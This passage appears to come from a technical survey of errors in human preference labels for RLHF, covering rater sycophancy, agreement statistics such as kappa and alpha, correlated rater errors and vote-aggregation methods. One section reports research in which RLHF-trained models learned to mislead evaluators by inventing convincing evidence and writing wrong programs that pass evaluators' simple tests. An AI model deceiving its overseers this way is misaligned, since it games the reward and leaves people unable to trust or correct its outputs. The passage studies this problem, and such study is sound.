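Raters may also favour a response because it agrees with the person who wrote the prompt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but being more truthful also raised a response's chance of winning.

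If two responses differed only in that one was truthful and the other agreed with the user's mistake, the regression implies that raters would choose the truthful one at least 44% of the time. This is because agreement alone would win at most about 56% of the time, and the other response's truthfulness reduces that. The real effects may be larger, because the method pulls its estimates towards zero, and GPT-4's truthfulness labels are not reference answers.

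Agreeing with a user who is right is also not a fault, and the regression does not separate this from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Some of the modest preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in HH-RLHF may therefore be justified. *SycoDrift*, a more recent dataset in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user claim for its validity, the stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell warranted agreement from agreement with a mistake.

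For a stricter test, they collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph correcting the user. It also wrote 4,096 paragraphs defending the misconception, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers compared each pair, making 1,330 judgements in all, and were told not to look anything up. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment tested whether an independent person could recognise the truth.

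The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, those that Anthropic's Claude 2 model found more plausible. Their average accuracy on these stayed above 50%, although that average can hide individual misconceptions that fooled most of the five raters. The hardest items also have the least certain reference answers. One of them, that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", is largely a matter of opinion, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

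The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive falsehood 95% of the time when the truthful response was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right". When the truthful response included a full explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the falsehood 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Raters therefore need to see corrections with explanations if they are to favor truthful responses, and even then they may need help with difficult topics.

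### A model that learned to convince its raters

Training a model on human approval can make raters less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelance evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. The reference answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as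 correct if it passed a much larger set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

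Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly raised the share that were correct. In the first row, evaluators' accuracy after training was 41.5% on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. With one judgement for each of the 250 questions, random guessing would give an accuracy that far from 50% less than 1% of the time. The result is somewhat less certain than that, because Wen and colleagues had at first focused on a different set of questions and reweighted the results afterwards. In the other two settings, accuracy fell towards 50% but stayed above it.

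Reduced effort does not explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer and wrote more tests when checking the trained model's programs. Most evaluators made more errors after the model was trained (71% to 90%, depending on the setting), so the averages were not driven by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, it became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to be the cause, as Shapira and colleagues' theory of amplification predicts.

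On reading questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. In one argument, the model cited invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing. Evaluators also marked more of the wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from their confidence ratings.

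The programming task provides unusually direct evidence that different people make the same mistakes. Two evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.63, but an evaluator's judgement had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If evaluators erred independently, their judgements would be related only through the truth, and the correlation between them would be 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Holding correctness fixed, the correlation that remains is

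(0.63 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.51

This is higher than the error correlation of 0.375 in Populations A and B.

The evaluators' testing habits suggest why. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, usually with simple inputs. Their judgements correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. Wen and colleagues used these two tests as the reward in the programming task, in place of human labels. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing.

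The evaluators judged one output at a time. They might notice the contradiction and look more closely if they saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, as in a preference pair. The models were also small by current standards, at 7 billion parameters. A more capable model would presumably be right more often, but its arguments for its remaining wrong answers might also be more persuasive.

### Swapped choices

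Raters can also be unreliable without sharing any error. Wu, who ran the label-flipping experiments on HH-RLHF, gave 50 raters 20 pairs each from the same dataset. Raters had to explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Raters failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters noticed none.

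Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped text. For example, one rater had picked an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, but when shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate". Another 35.5% of the explanations were too vague to match either response. A further 34.5% matched the response the rater had really chosen, so many raters who missed the swap still remembered something of their original reasons.

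These results suggest that many preferences are weakly held, but they are not evidence of shared error, which would require raters to be drawn to the same wrong response. Each swap reversed the rater's own choice, so if two raters had chosen different responses to the same prompt, the swaps would have pushed them in opposite directions. The pairs also had no reference answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. A normal labelling job records the choice before anyone can swap it.

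Wu's raters agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If the two groups' errors were independent, each group would be about 67% accurate, by the same arithmetic as for the researchers' 63% agreement. Shared errors would have raised their agreement, because people who make the same mistake give the same label.

### How common such pairs are

None of these studies shows how many below-chance pairs a typical training dataset contains, because the researchers selected or constructed most of the items. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 generate their errors, Sharma and colleagues picked the most persuasive of thousands of falsehoods, and Wen and colleagues trained a model until its errors were convincing. Koriat notes that the answer most people give to a general-knowledge question is usually correct.

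If raters are right on 42% of conflict pairs, as Wu and Aji's crowdworkers were, and on 80% of all other pairs, conflict pairs would have to make up 79% of a dataset to bring its overall accuracy below 50%.

The responses that Hosking and colleagues' models wrote without special instructions are closer to ordinary data, and the researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of them. If errors occurred independently, about a third of pairs drawn from such responses would contain exactly one response with an error. Crowdworkers would miss most of those errors. A rater who misses the error chooses for some other reason, and will be wrong more than half the time only if that reason tends to favour the response with the error.

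Raters in that study may have favoured wrong responses when they were assertive, but their preference for complexity seems to have led them towards correct ones. They gave higher quality scores to responses that seemed more complex, and the researchers found errors in 18.6% of responses written in complex language, compared with 25.0% of those in simple language. Only a check of randomly chosen pairs from real training data could show which effect is larger.

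Even a rare error can affect the reward model if it is consistent and the rest of the data doesn't contradict it. Zhang and colleagues removed all responses with lists from a dataset of about 70,000 pairs, then added pairs in which the response with a list always won. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred a response with a list to an otherwise identical one without it 77.5% of the time, up from 51%.

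## Agreement statistics: what they show and what they miss

Without reference answers, developers often judge their labels by how often raters agree. Agreement is easy to measure because it only requires two or more people to label some of the same pairs. High agreement means similar raters would probably produce similar labels, but those labels can still be wrong, since raters who share an error also agree.

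### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey the statistics that correct this figure for chance. In their first example, two people sort 100 utterances into two categories. The same counts work for two raters who choose between a left and a right response:

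| | Rater 2 chose left | Rater 2 chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose left | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1 chose right | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 pairs, so percent agreement is 70%. They would agree on some pairs even if they ignored the responses, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

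Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected. The versions differ in how they calculate expected agreement:

- Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses each rater's own label frequencies. Rater 1 chose left 30% of the time and Rater 2 chose left 40% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.348.
- Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels. Left received 70 of the 200 labels, so expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and kappa is 0.341. This version also works for larger panels, where observed agreement is the average share of rater pairings that agree. If three raters split two to one, one of the three pairings agrees.

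Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 differ, which is 2 × 70 × 130 / (200 × 199) = 0.457. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30/0.457 = 0.344. Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others, which is useful if raters answer on a five-point scale. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend alpha when not every rater has seen every item, as is usual in preference labelling.

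### What "chance" means in kappa

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is the agreement expected from raters who label without looking at the content but keep the same label frequencies. The calculation doesn't use reference answers, so two raters who make the same mistake on every pair have a kappa of 1 and an accuracy of zero.

A kappa near zero doesn't imply low accuracy either. Artstein and Poesio discuss a case where 95% of the items belong in one category. Two raters who label at random with those frequencies will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, and each will also be right 90.5% of the time. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore give a slightly negative kappa. Artstein and Poesio defend the low score because raters who hardly ever agree on the rare category haven't shown that they can recognise it.

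When one category is much more common than the others, raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to assess whether retrieved documents supported an answer. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but 86% of the answers were rated "fully supported". If all four judges used that category equally often, Fleiss' kappa was below 0.4. On another question, where they would agree 50.1% of the time by chance, the judges agreed 99.9% of the time and kappa was 0.998.

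For preference pairs, the frequencies depend on what one calls the two labels. If the responses appear in random positions, left and right each win about half the time. Expected agreement is then 50%, and

kappa = 2 × percent agreement − 1

But a developer could also record each choice as "longer" or "shorter". Suppose raters ignore quality and each independently picks the longer response 80% of the time. Two raters will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Kappa is 0.36 with the labels "left" and "right", but zero with "longer" and "shorter", because expected agreement is then also 68%. By calculating kappa both ways, the developer could therefore see how much of the agreement comes from a shared preference for length, though not whether that preference is a mistake.

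Artstein and Poesio concede that deciding how much agreement is enough is "little more than a black art". Researchers often call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate", and many treat 0.8 as the standard for reliable data. With balanced labels, a kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Raters of AI responses rarely come close to 90% agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on HH-RLHF, and describes this as poor. Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement, and evaluated the most prolific ones mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

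The pairs may also have been unusually hard to judge. Shen and colleagues note that agreement falls as two responses become closer in quality, and they found that the responses within a pair are much more similar in meaning in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, another public dataset. They did not measure similarity in quality, so this only suggests that the HH-RLHF pairs were harder.

Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement between raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. OpenAI had chosen these raters with a screening test. A second group, hired through the same vendors without the test, agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time.

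Newer datasets cover a similar range. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. On average, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, which is what the formula for balanced labels gives for that agreement rate. Kappa was highest for law (0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35), as one would expect if taste matters more in the arts.

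For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters agreed on only 57.6% of preferences on average. One pair agreed 49.1% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their own comparisons chose the same side only 68.0% of the time overall. This makes 63% agreement between different people less alarming, although the two figures come from different tasks.

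### Two accuracies for every agreement rate

Suppose two raters are each right with probability p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives two answers:

p = (1 ± √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If agreement is 63%, the square root of 2 × 0.63 − 1 is 0.51, so the probability p that a rater is right is either 75.5% or 24.5%. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong. Kappa has the same limitation because, with balanced labels, it equals (2p − 1)², the square of the signal in the label-flipping experiments, and squaring removes the sign.

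| Dataset | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Accuracy if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | Raters with each other | 57.6% | 69.5% or 30.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 75.5% or 24.5% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 82.7% or 17.3% |
| InstructGPT | Raters with each other | 73% | 83.9% or 16.1% |
| *TaP* | Raters with each other | 80% | 88.7% or 11.3% |

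The last column is also based on the assumption that everyone is equally accurate. If Anthropic's researchers had been right every time, the crowdworkers would have been right 63% of the time. Accuracy means little where preferences are a matter of taste, as many in AttuneBench probably are.

Most people would dismiss the lower solution as absurd for a whole dataset, and they would usually be right. It is much less absurd for a group of conflict pairs. Correlated errors are a more general problem. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then

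agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

Raters who agree 63% of the time could be 75.5% accurate with uncorrelated errors, 60% accurate with an error correlation of 0.23, or 50% accurate with a correlation of 0.26. So 75.5% is an upper bound on their accuracy rather than an estimate of it, unless their errors are negatively correlated.

Populations A and B, from the theory of majority votes, show how little agreement reveals about the majority label. If a share a of raters are right on a pair, two raters agree on it with probability a² + (1 − a)². Averaged over all pairs, this gives

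- Population A: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.6²) = 71.2%
- Population B: 0.2 × (0.052² + 0.948²) + 0.8 × (0.787² + 0.213²) = 71.2%

As panels grow, the majority's accuracy approaches 40% in A and 80% in B. Kappa for left and right labels is 0.42 in both, close to the value Lv and colleagues measured.

With many raters on each pair, a developer could tell A from B by how the votes split, but the labels alone would not show which side of a split is right. If 60% of raters, instead of 40%, were right on each of A's difficult pairs, the votes would still split 60 to 40 on those pairs. Agreement, kappa and every other statistic of the votes would stay the same, while the majority's accuracy in a very large panel would rise from 40% to 100%.

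Agreement is also an unreliable guide to how well a reward model can perform. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate between experts as a practical upper limit for any model trained on their labels. They conclude that their model, which matched 65.7% of the labels in a test, fails mainly on ambiguous pairs. But each test label was the majority vote of three experts, which is easier to predict than one expert's vote. The limit is 71.4% only if experts always agree on some pairs and are equally likely to choose either response on all the others. If every pair is equally hard, a perfect model would match 92% of the majority labels.

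Agreement between AI judges is even harder to interpret. In TaP, they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. They might be more accurate than people or share more errors, as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

Agreement is better evidence when the raters have different biases. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They will often disagree, but a recommendation they share deserves more trust than one shared by two analysts with the same bias. Likewise, if a rater who likes long answers and one who likes short answers choose the same response, length is unlikely to be the reason.

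### When similarity to other raters predicts accuracy

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, worked out when agreement can identify the most accurate raters. If a rater has accuracy pᵢ and a comparison rater has accuracy p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

pᵢ·p + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − p)

If another rater has accuracy pⱼ, that rater's agreement with the same comparison rater is higher by

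(pⱼ − pᵢ)(2p − 1)

When p is above 50%, more accurate raters therefore agree more often with the comparison rater. When p is below 50%, the least accurate raters agree most often. In practice, p is unknown, so Kurvers and colleagues use each person's average agreement with everyone else.

They tested this on four sets of judgements with known answers. The rank correlation between a person's average agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 for 40 dermatologists diagnosing skin lesions. It was 0.84 for 90 people forecasting political events and also for 99 people judging which of two cities is larger. Around 20 to 30 judgements per person were enough to identify the better performers. Accurate people agreed with each other because they gave the same right answers, while less accurate people made many different mistakes.

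People who agreed more with the rest were more accurate only on cases that the majority got right. Kurvers and colleagues call the other cases "wicked". They also warn that the method can fail if errors are correlated differently in different groups of cases, even when average accuracy is above 50%.

Conflict pairs can cause this failure. In the earlier dataset, a tenth of the pairs are conflict pairs, and typical raters are right on 40% of those and 80% of the rest. Suppose a careful rater is right 80% of the time on both. On ordinary pairs, the careful rater agrees with a typical rater 68% of the time, as often as two typical raters agree. On conflict pairs, the careful rater agrees with a typical rater 44% of the time, while two typical raters agree 52% of the time. Overall, the careful rater is more accurate than typical raters (80% versus 76%) but agrees with them less often than they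 agree with each other (65.6% versus 66.4%), so a developer who ranked raters by agreement would put the most accurate one last.

### Disagreement with a pattern

A model can learn much more from one dataset than from another with the same agreement. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed this with simulated data. They generated 3,000 items, each with a feature that helped predict which of five labels was correct. They then added errors to the labels to produce datasets with a Cohen's kappa from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network on 2,000 items from each. They tested each network on the remaining 1,000 items against both the correct labels and the labels with errors, which are normally all a developer has.

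When the label errors were random, the network did not learn them, even when kappa was very low. Its true accuracy was higher than its score on the faulty test labels, because it was sometimes right when the test label was wrong.

When the simulated rater instead used one label too often, the network learned to do the same. This raised its score on the faulty test labels, so below a certain kappa the network seemed more accurate than it was. That threshold was about 0.55 when the feature predicted the correct label very well. With a moderately predictive feature, the problem appeared at values of kappa that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weakly predictive one, it could appear even above 0.8. In the confident-tone example, the raters' bias inflates the reward model's score in the same way when its developer tests it on more of their labels.

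Reidsma and Carletta recommend testing whether two raters' labels are related on the items where they disagree. A relation indicates a pattern that a model could learn. The test needs adapting for preference pairs, because with only two labels, one rater's choice in a disagreement always determines the other's. A developer could instead check whether one rater picks the longer response in most disagreements. But this check would miss the bias if both raters always picked the longer response, because they would never disagree.

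### What agreement is good for

Agreement is still useful for finding careless raters. A rater who answers at random agrees with every other rater half the time, regardless of how accurate the others are. Among raters who normally agree on 73% of pairs, the difference should be noticeable after about 40 shared pairs. Agreement far below 50% could mean that a rater has misread the scale.

Low agreement can also be a sign of unclear instructions. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that some crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked which response was better overall. When helpfulness and safety were separate questions, agreement was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. The single question probably left raters to decide for themselves how to weigh a helpful but risky answer against a safe but useless one.

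Pursuing agreement for its own sake is a mistake, however. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who defined categories of television violence so strictly that raters agreed well, but the categories made little sense. *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, was put in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, raters told to always choose the longer response would agree almost perfectly, whether or not it was better. Agreement also rises if raters discuss their answers, so Artstein and Poesio stress that raters must work independently.

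Finally, disagreement helps identify close calls. In *VeriTrail* (2025), people checked claims against news articles and could say when they were unsure. Krippendorff's alpha dropped to 0.38 on claims where at least one person said they were unsure. A developer could use such disagreement to decide which pairs to send to an expert. This would work for the difficult pairs in Population A, where raters split 60 to 40, but not for the bad pairs in Population B, where about 95% of raters choose the same wrong response.

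## Measuring shared errors against known answers

A developer needs reference answers to tell whether raters agree because they are right or because they share errors. A sample of pairs is enough, since the aim is to measure the raters rather than correct every label.

### The direct method

The measurement has five steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from the dataset and get reference answers for them, either from a checkable fact or from experts who haven't seen the raters' labels.
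2. Have every rater on a panel judge every pair in the sample, and mark each judgement right or wrong.
3. Calculate the correlation between the errors of every two raters.
4. Average these correlations and convert the average to an effective number of raters, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).
5. Compare the accuracy of the panel's majority with that of simulated raters who have the same error rates but err independently.

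For the third step, let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of pairs on which the two raters are wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. Then

error correlation = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, one rater is wrong on 60 and the other on 50, with 30 of those pairs in common. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 15 pairs. The correlation between their errors is 0.38, and for nine raters with that average correlation, the effective number of independent raters is 2.2.

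The fifth step is necessary because panels with the same effective number can differ greatly in how accurate their majorities are. The developer can also use the marked judgements to see which pairs most raters got wrong, and whether these are mainly conflict pairs. If the records include vendors and dates, the developer can check whether raters who worked under the same conditions share more errors than others, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect.

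Mistakes in the reference answers make raters' errors look correlated. If a few reference answers are wrong, the developer would mark two perfect raters wrong on the same pairs, which gives a correlation of 1. If raters are right 80% of the time and err independently, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the measured correlation is 0.10 instead of zero.

### Nine AI judges

Kohli applied this method to nine AI judges from seven model families, using 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. RewardBench consists of preference pairs.

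| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

For the simulation on MNLI, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label for a given reference answer, such as "contradiction", separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people. Kohli then drew each judge's vote at random from those rates, 10,000 times per item, and took the majority each time. The real majority's accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than the simulated majority's.

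All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 items where the judges were unanimous, their label was wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Kohli reports that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the MNLI shortfall, but that figure uses human disagreement to measure difficulty. An item can be easy for people and still mislead language models. As in Populations A and B, all of the correlation could come from some items being harder for the judges. Kohli's result therefore shows that human disagreement poorly predicts which items AI judges get wrong, not that the judges influence each other.

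Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, the error correlation was only 0.05 higher within model families than between them, and the most correlated pair (0.60) was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Weighting judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI, even though Kohli used reference answers to set the weights. The Dawid-Skene method, which needs no reference answers, lost 1.3 points on MNLI but gained 0.8 on AlphaNLI. That gain closed 11% of the AlphaNLI shortfall, the best result for any method Kohli considers stable. Weights based on error correlations closed 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

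### Comparing people with their own majority

For human raters, Kohli gives effective numbers of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice those of the AI judges. Each item in the three datasets has 100 human labels, and Kohli simulated a panel by drawing ten of them per item and treating them as the votes of ten interchangeable raters. The effective numbers imply error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16.

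This doesn't show that people share fewer errors than AI judges, because each item's reference answer was the majority of the same 100 labels. If 90 people make the same mistake, their answer becomes the reference, and the 10 who were right are counted as wrong.

In Population B, if the majority vote of 100 raters supplied the reference answers, the nearly unanimous mistakes on the bad fifth of pairs would all count as correct. The measured correlation would fall from 0.375 to 0.03, and the effective number of raters in a group of ten would appear to rise from 2.3 to 8.

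The same flaw can make the AI judges look worse, because judges who are right where most people are wrong are all marked wrong together. RewardBench avoids both problems because its reference answers are fixed labels, not votes by the raters under study. The judges' error correlation was highest on RewardBench, but Kohli gives no human figure for those pairs. For comparison, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, which used tests to establish the correct answers, the programming evaluators had an error correlation of about 0.51. It is still unknown whether people or AI judges share more errors on ordinary preference pairs.

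### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

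Exceeding the agreement expected from random choice is only weak evidence of correlated errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even independent models would choose those more often. More troubling, accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models having the same developer. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

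How often two raters agree when both are wrong doesn't measure shared errors on preference pairs. Each pair has only one wrong response, so two raters who are both wrong must have chosen the same one. A developer has to use the correlation between the raters' errors instead.

Kim and colleagues also used each model as a judge, treating its answers as correct and grading the other models against them. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers they had in common. It underrated models that were more accurate.

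The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which the paper presents as knowledge that no rule can recover without reference answers. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

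### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Reference answers are expensive, and statisticians have long looked for ways to do without them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true facts. Applied to raters, their method works like this:

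1. Guess the correct label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is called expectation-maximisation. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a version that keeps only the most probable label in each round instead of the probabilities. The result can depend on the initial guess.

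The third step multiplies the probabilities of the individual votes:

P(label given the votes) ∝ P(label) × P(vote 1 given label) × P(vote 2 given label) × …

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time disagrees with two who are each right 60% of the time. If both labels are equally common, multiplying the two weaker raters' odds gives odds of 9 to 1.5 × 1.5, or 4 to 1, in favour of the first rater. Multiplying is valid only if the raters err independently given the correct label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out. If the two weaker raters always vote alike, the second adds no information, and the odds should be 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1. Multiplying therefore gives too much weight to raters who share errors.

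It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal anyone's accuracy, but three raters are enough. Define a rater's reliability as θ = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. If labels are balanced and errors independent, the agreement rate of two raters, doubled and reduced by 1, equals the product of their reliabilities. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

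θ₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

Rater 1's reliability is therefore either 0.8 or −0.8, which means an accuracy of 90% or 10%. In the first case the other two raters are right 80% and 70% of the time, and in the second 20% and 30%. Both cases produce the same votes. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that the accuracies can be recovered if at least three raters are informative and the raters' average reliability is positive. The votes alone cannot show that the average is positive, so this must be assumed or checked against a few reference answers.

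Even with an anchor for the whole dataset, accuracy estimates for conflict pairs can be wrong. The usual method gives each rater one set of error rates for all items, so it can't represent a rater who is right on most pairs but usually wrong on one kind. In Population B, someone who assumed independent errors would infer 83% accuracy from the 71% agreement, but the true accuracy is 64%.

Dawid-Skene can handle a shared bias better if the developer already suspects which feature causes it. In the confident-tone example, raters choose the confident response 92% of the time when it is better and 62% of the time when it is worse. If the developer records votes as "more confident" and "less confident" instead of "left" and "right", the method can find these two groups of pairs. When five raters then split 3–2 for the confident response, the probability that the other response is better is almost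 two in three. But the votes would look the same if the confident response were always better and raters found some pairs harder than others, so the developer needs reference answers to rule that out.

### Models in which raters can err together

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) extended Dawid-Skene to groups of raters who share a source of information. In this model, each group has a hidden opinion about every item, which its members copy imperfectly, and different groups err independently.

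The model has a test for dependence that needs no reference answers. Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let c₁₂ be the covariance between the votes of raters 1 and 2. If four raters are independent, then

c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

With balanced labels and 80% accuracy, every covariance is 0.36, and both sides of the equation are 0.13. If raters 1 and 2 share errors and their covariance rises to 0.60, the left side becomes 0.22 while the right side stays the same. The mismatch shows that some of the raters are dependent, and comparing many sets of four raters identifies which ones.

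If a single hidden cause affects all the raters equally, every covariance can rise to 0.60, and the two sides match again. The developer would then conclude that the raters are independent and right 89% of the time. Jaffe and colleagues note that a model with one hidden opinion can be identical to the original Dawid-Skene model, with the opinion replacing the truth. Their method could therefore detect that one vendor's staff misread the guidelines in the same way, but not that all raters prefer longer responses.

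Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, allow for causes that affect all the raters. They model AI judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and other hidden factors, such as length. One version of CARE first finds which judges are directly related, then forms three roughly independent groups of judges. It uses the relations among them to separate the hidden factors. They tested this on panels of 11 to 20 fairly small models. The table gives the share of preference pairs on which each method matched the dataset's own label.

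| Preference pairs | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 56.4% |
| PKU, better response | 70.1% | 55.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.1% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 62.6% | 61.2% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 70.5% | 81.4% |

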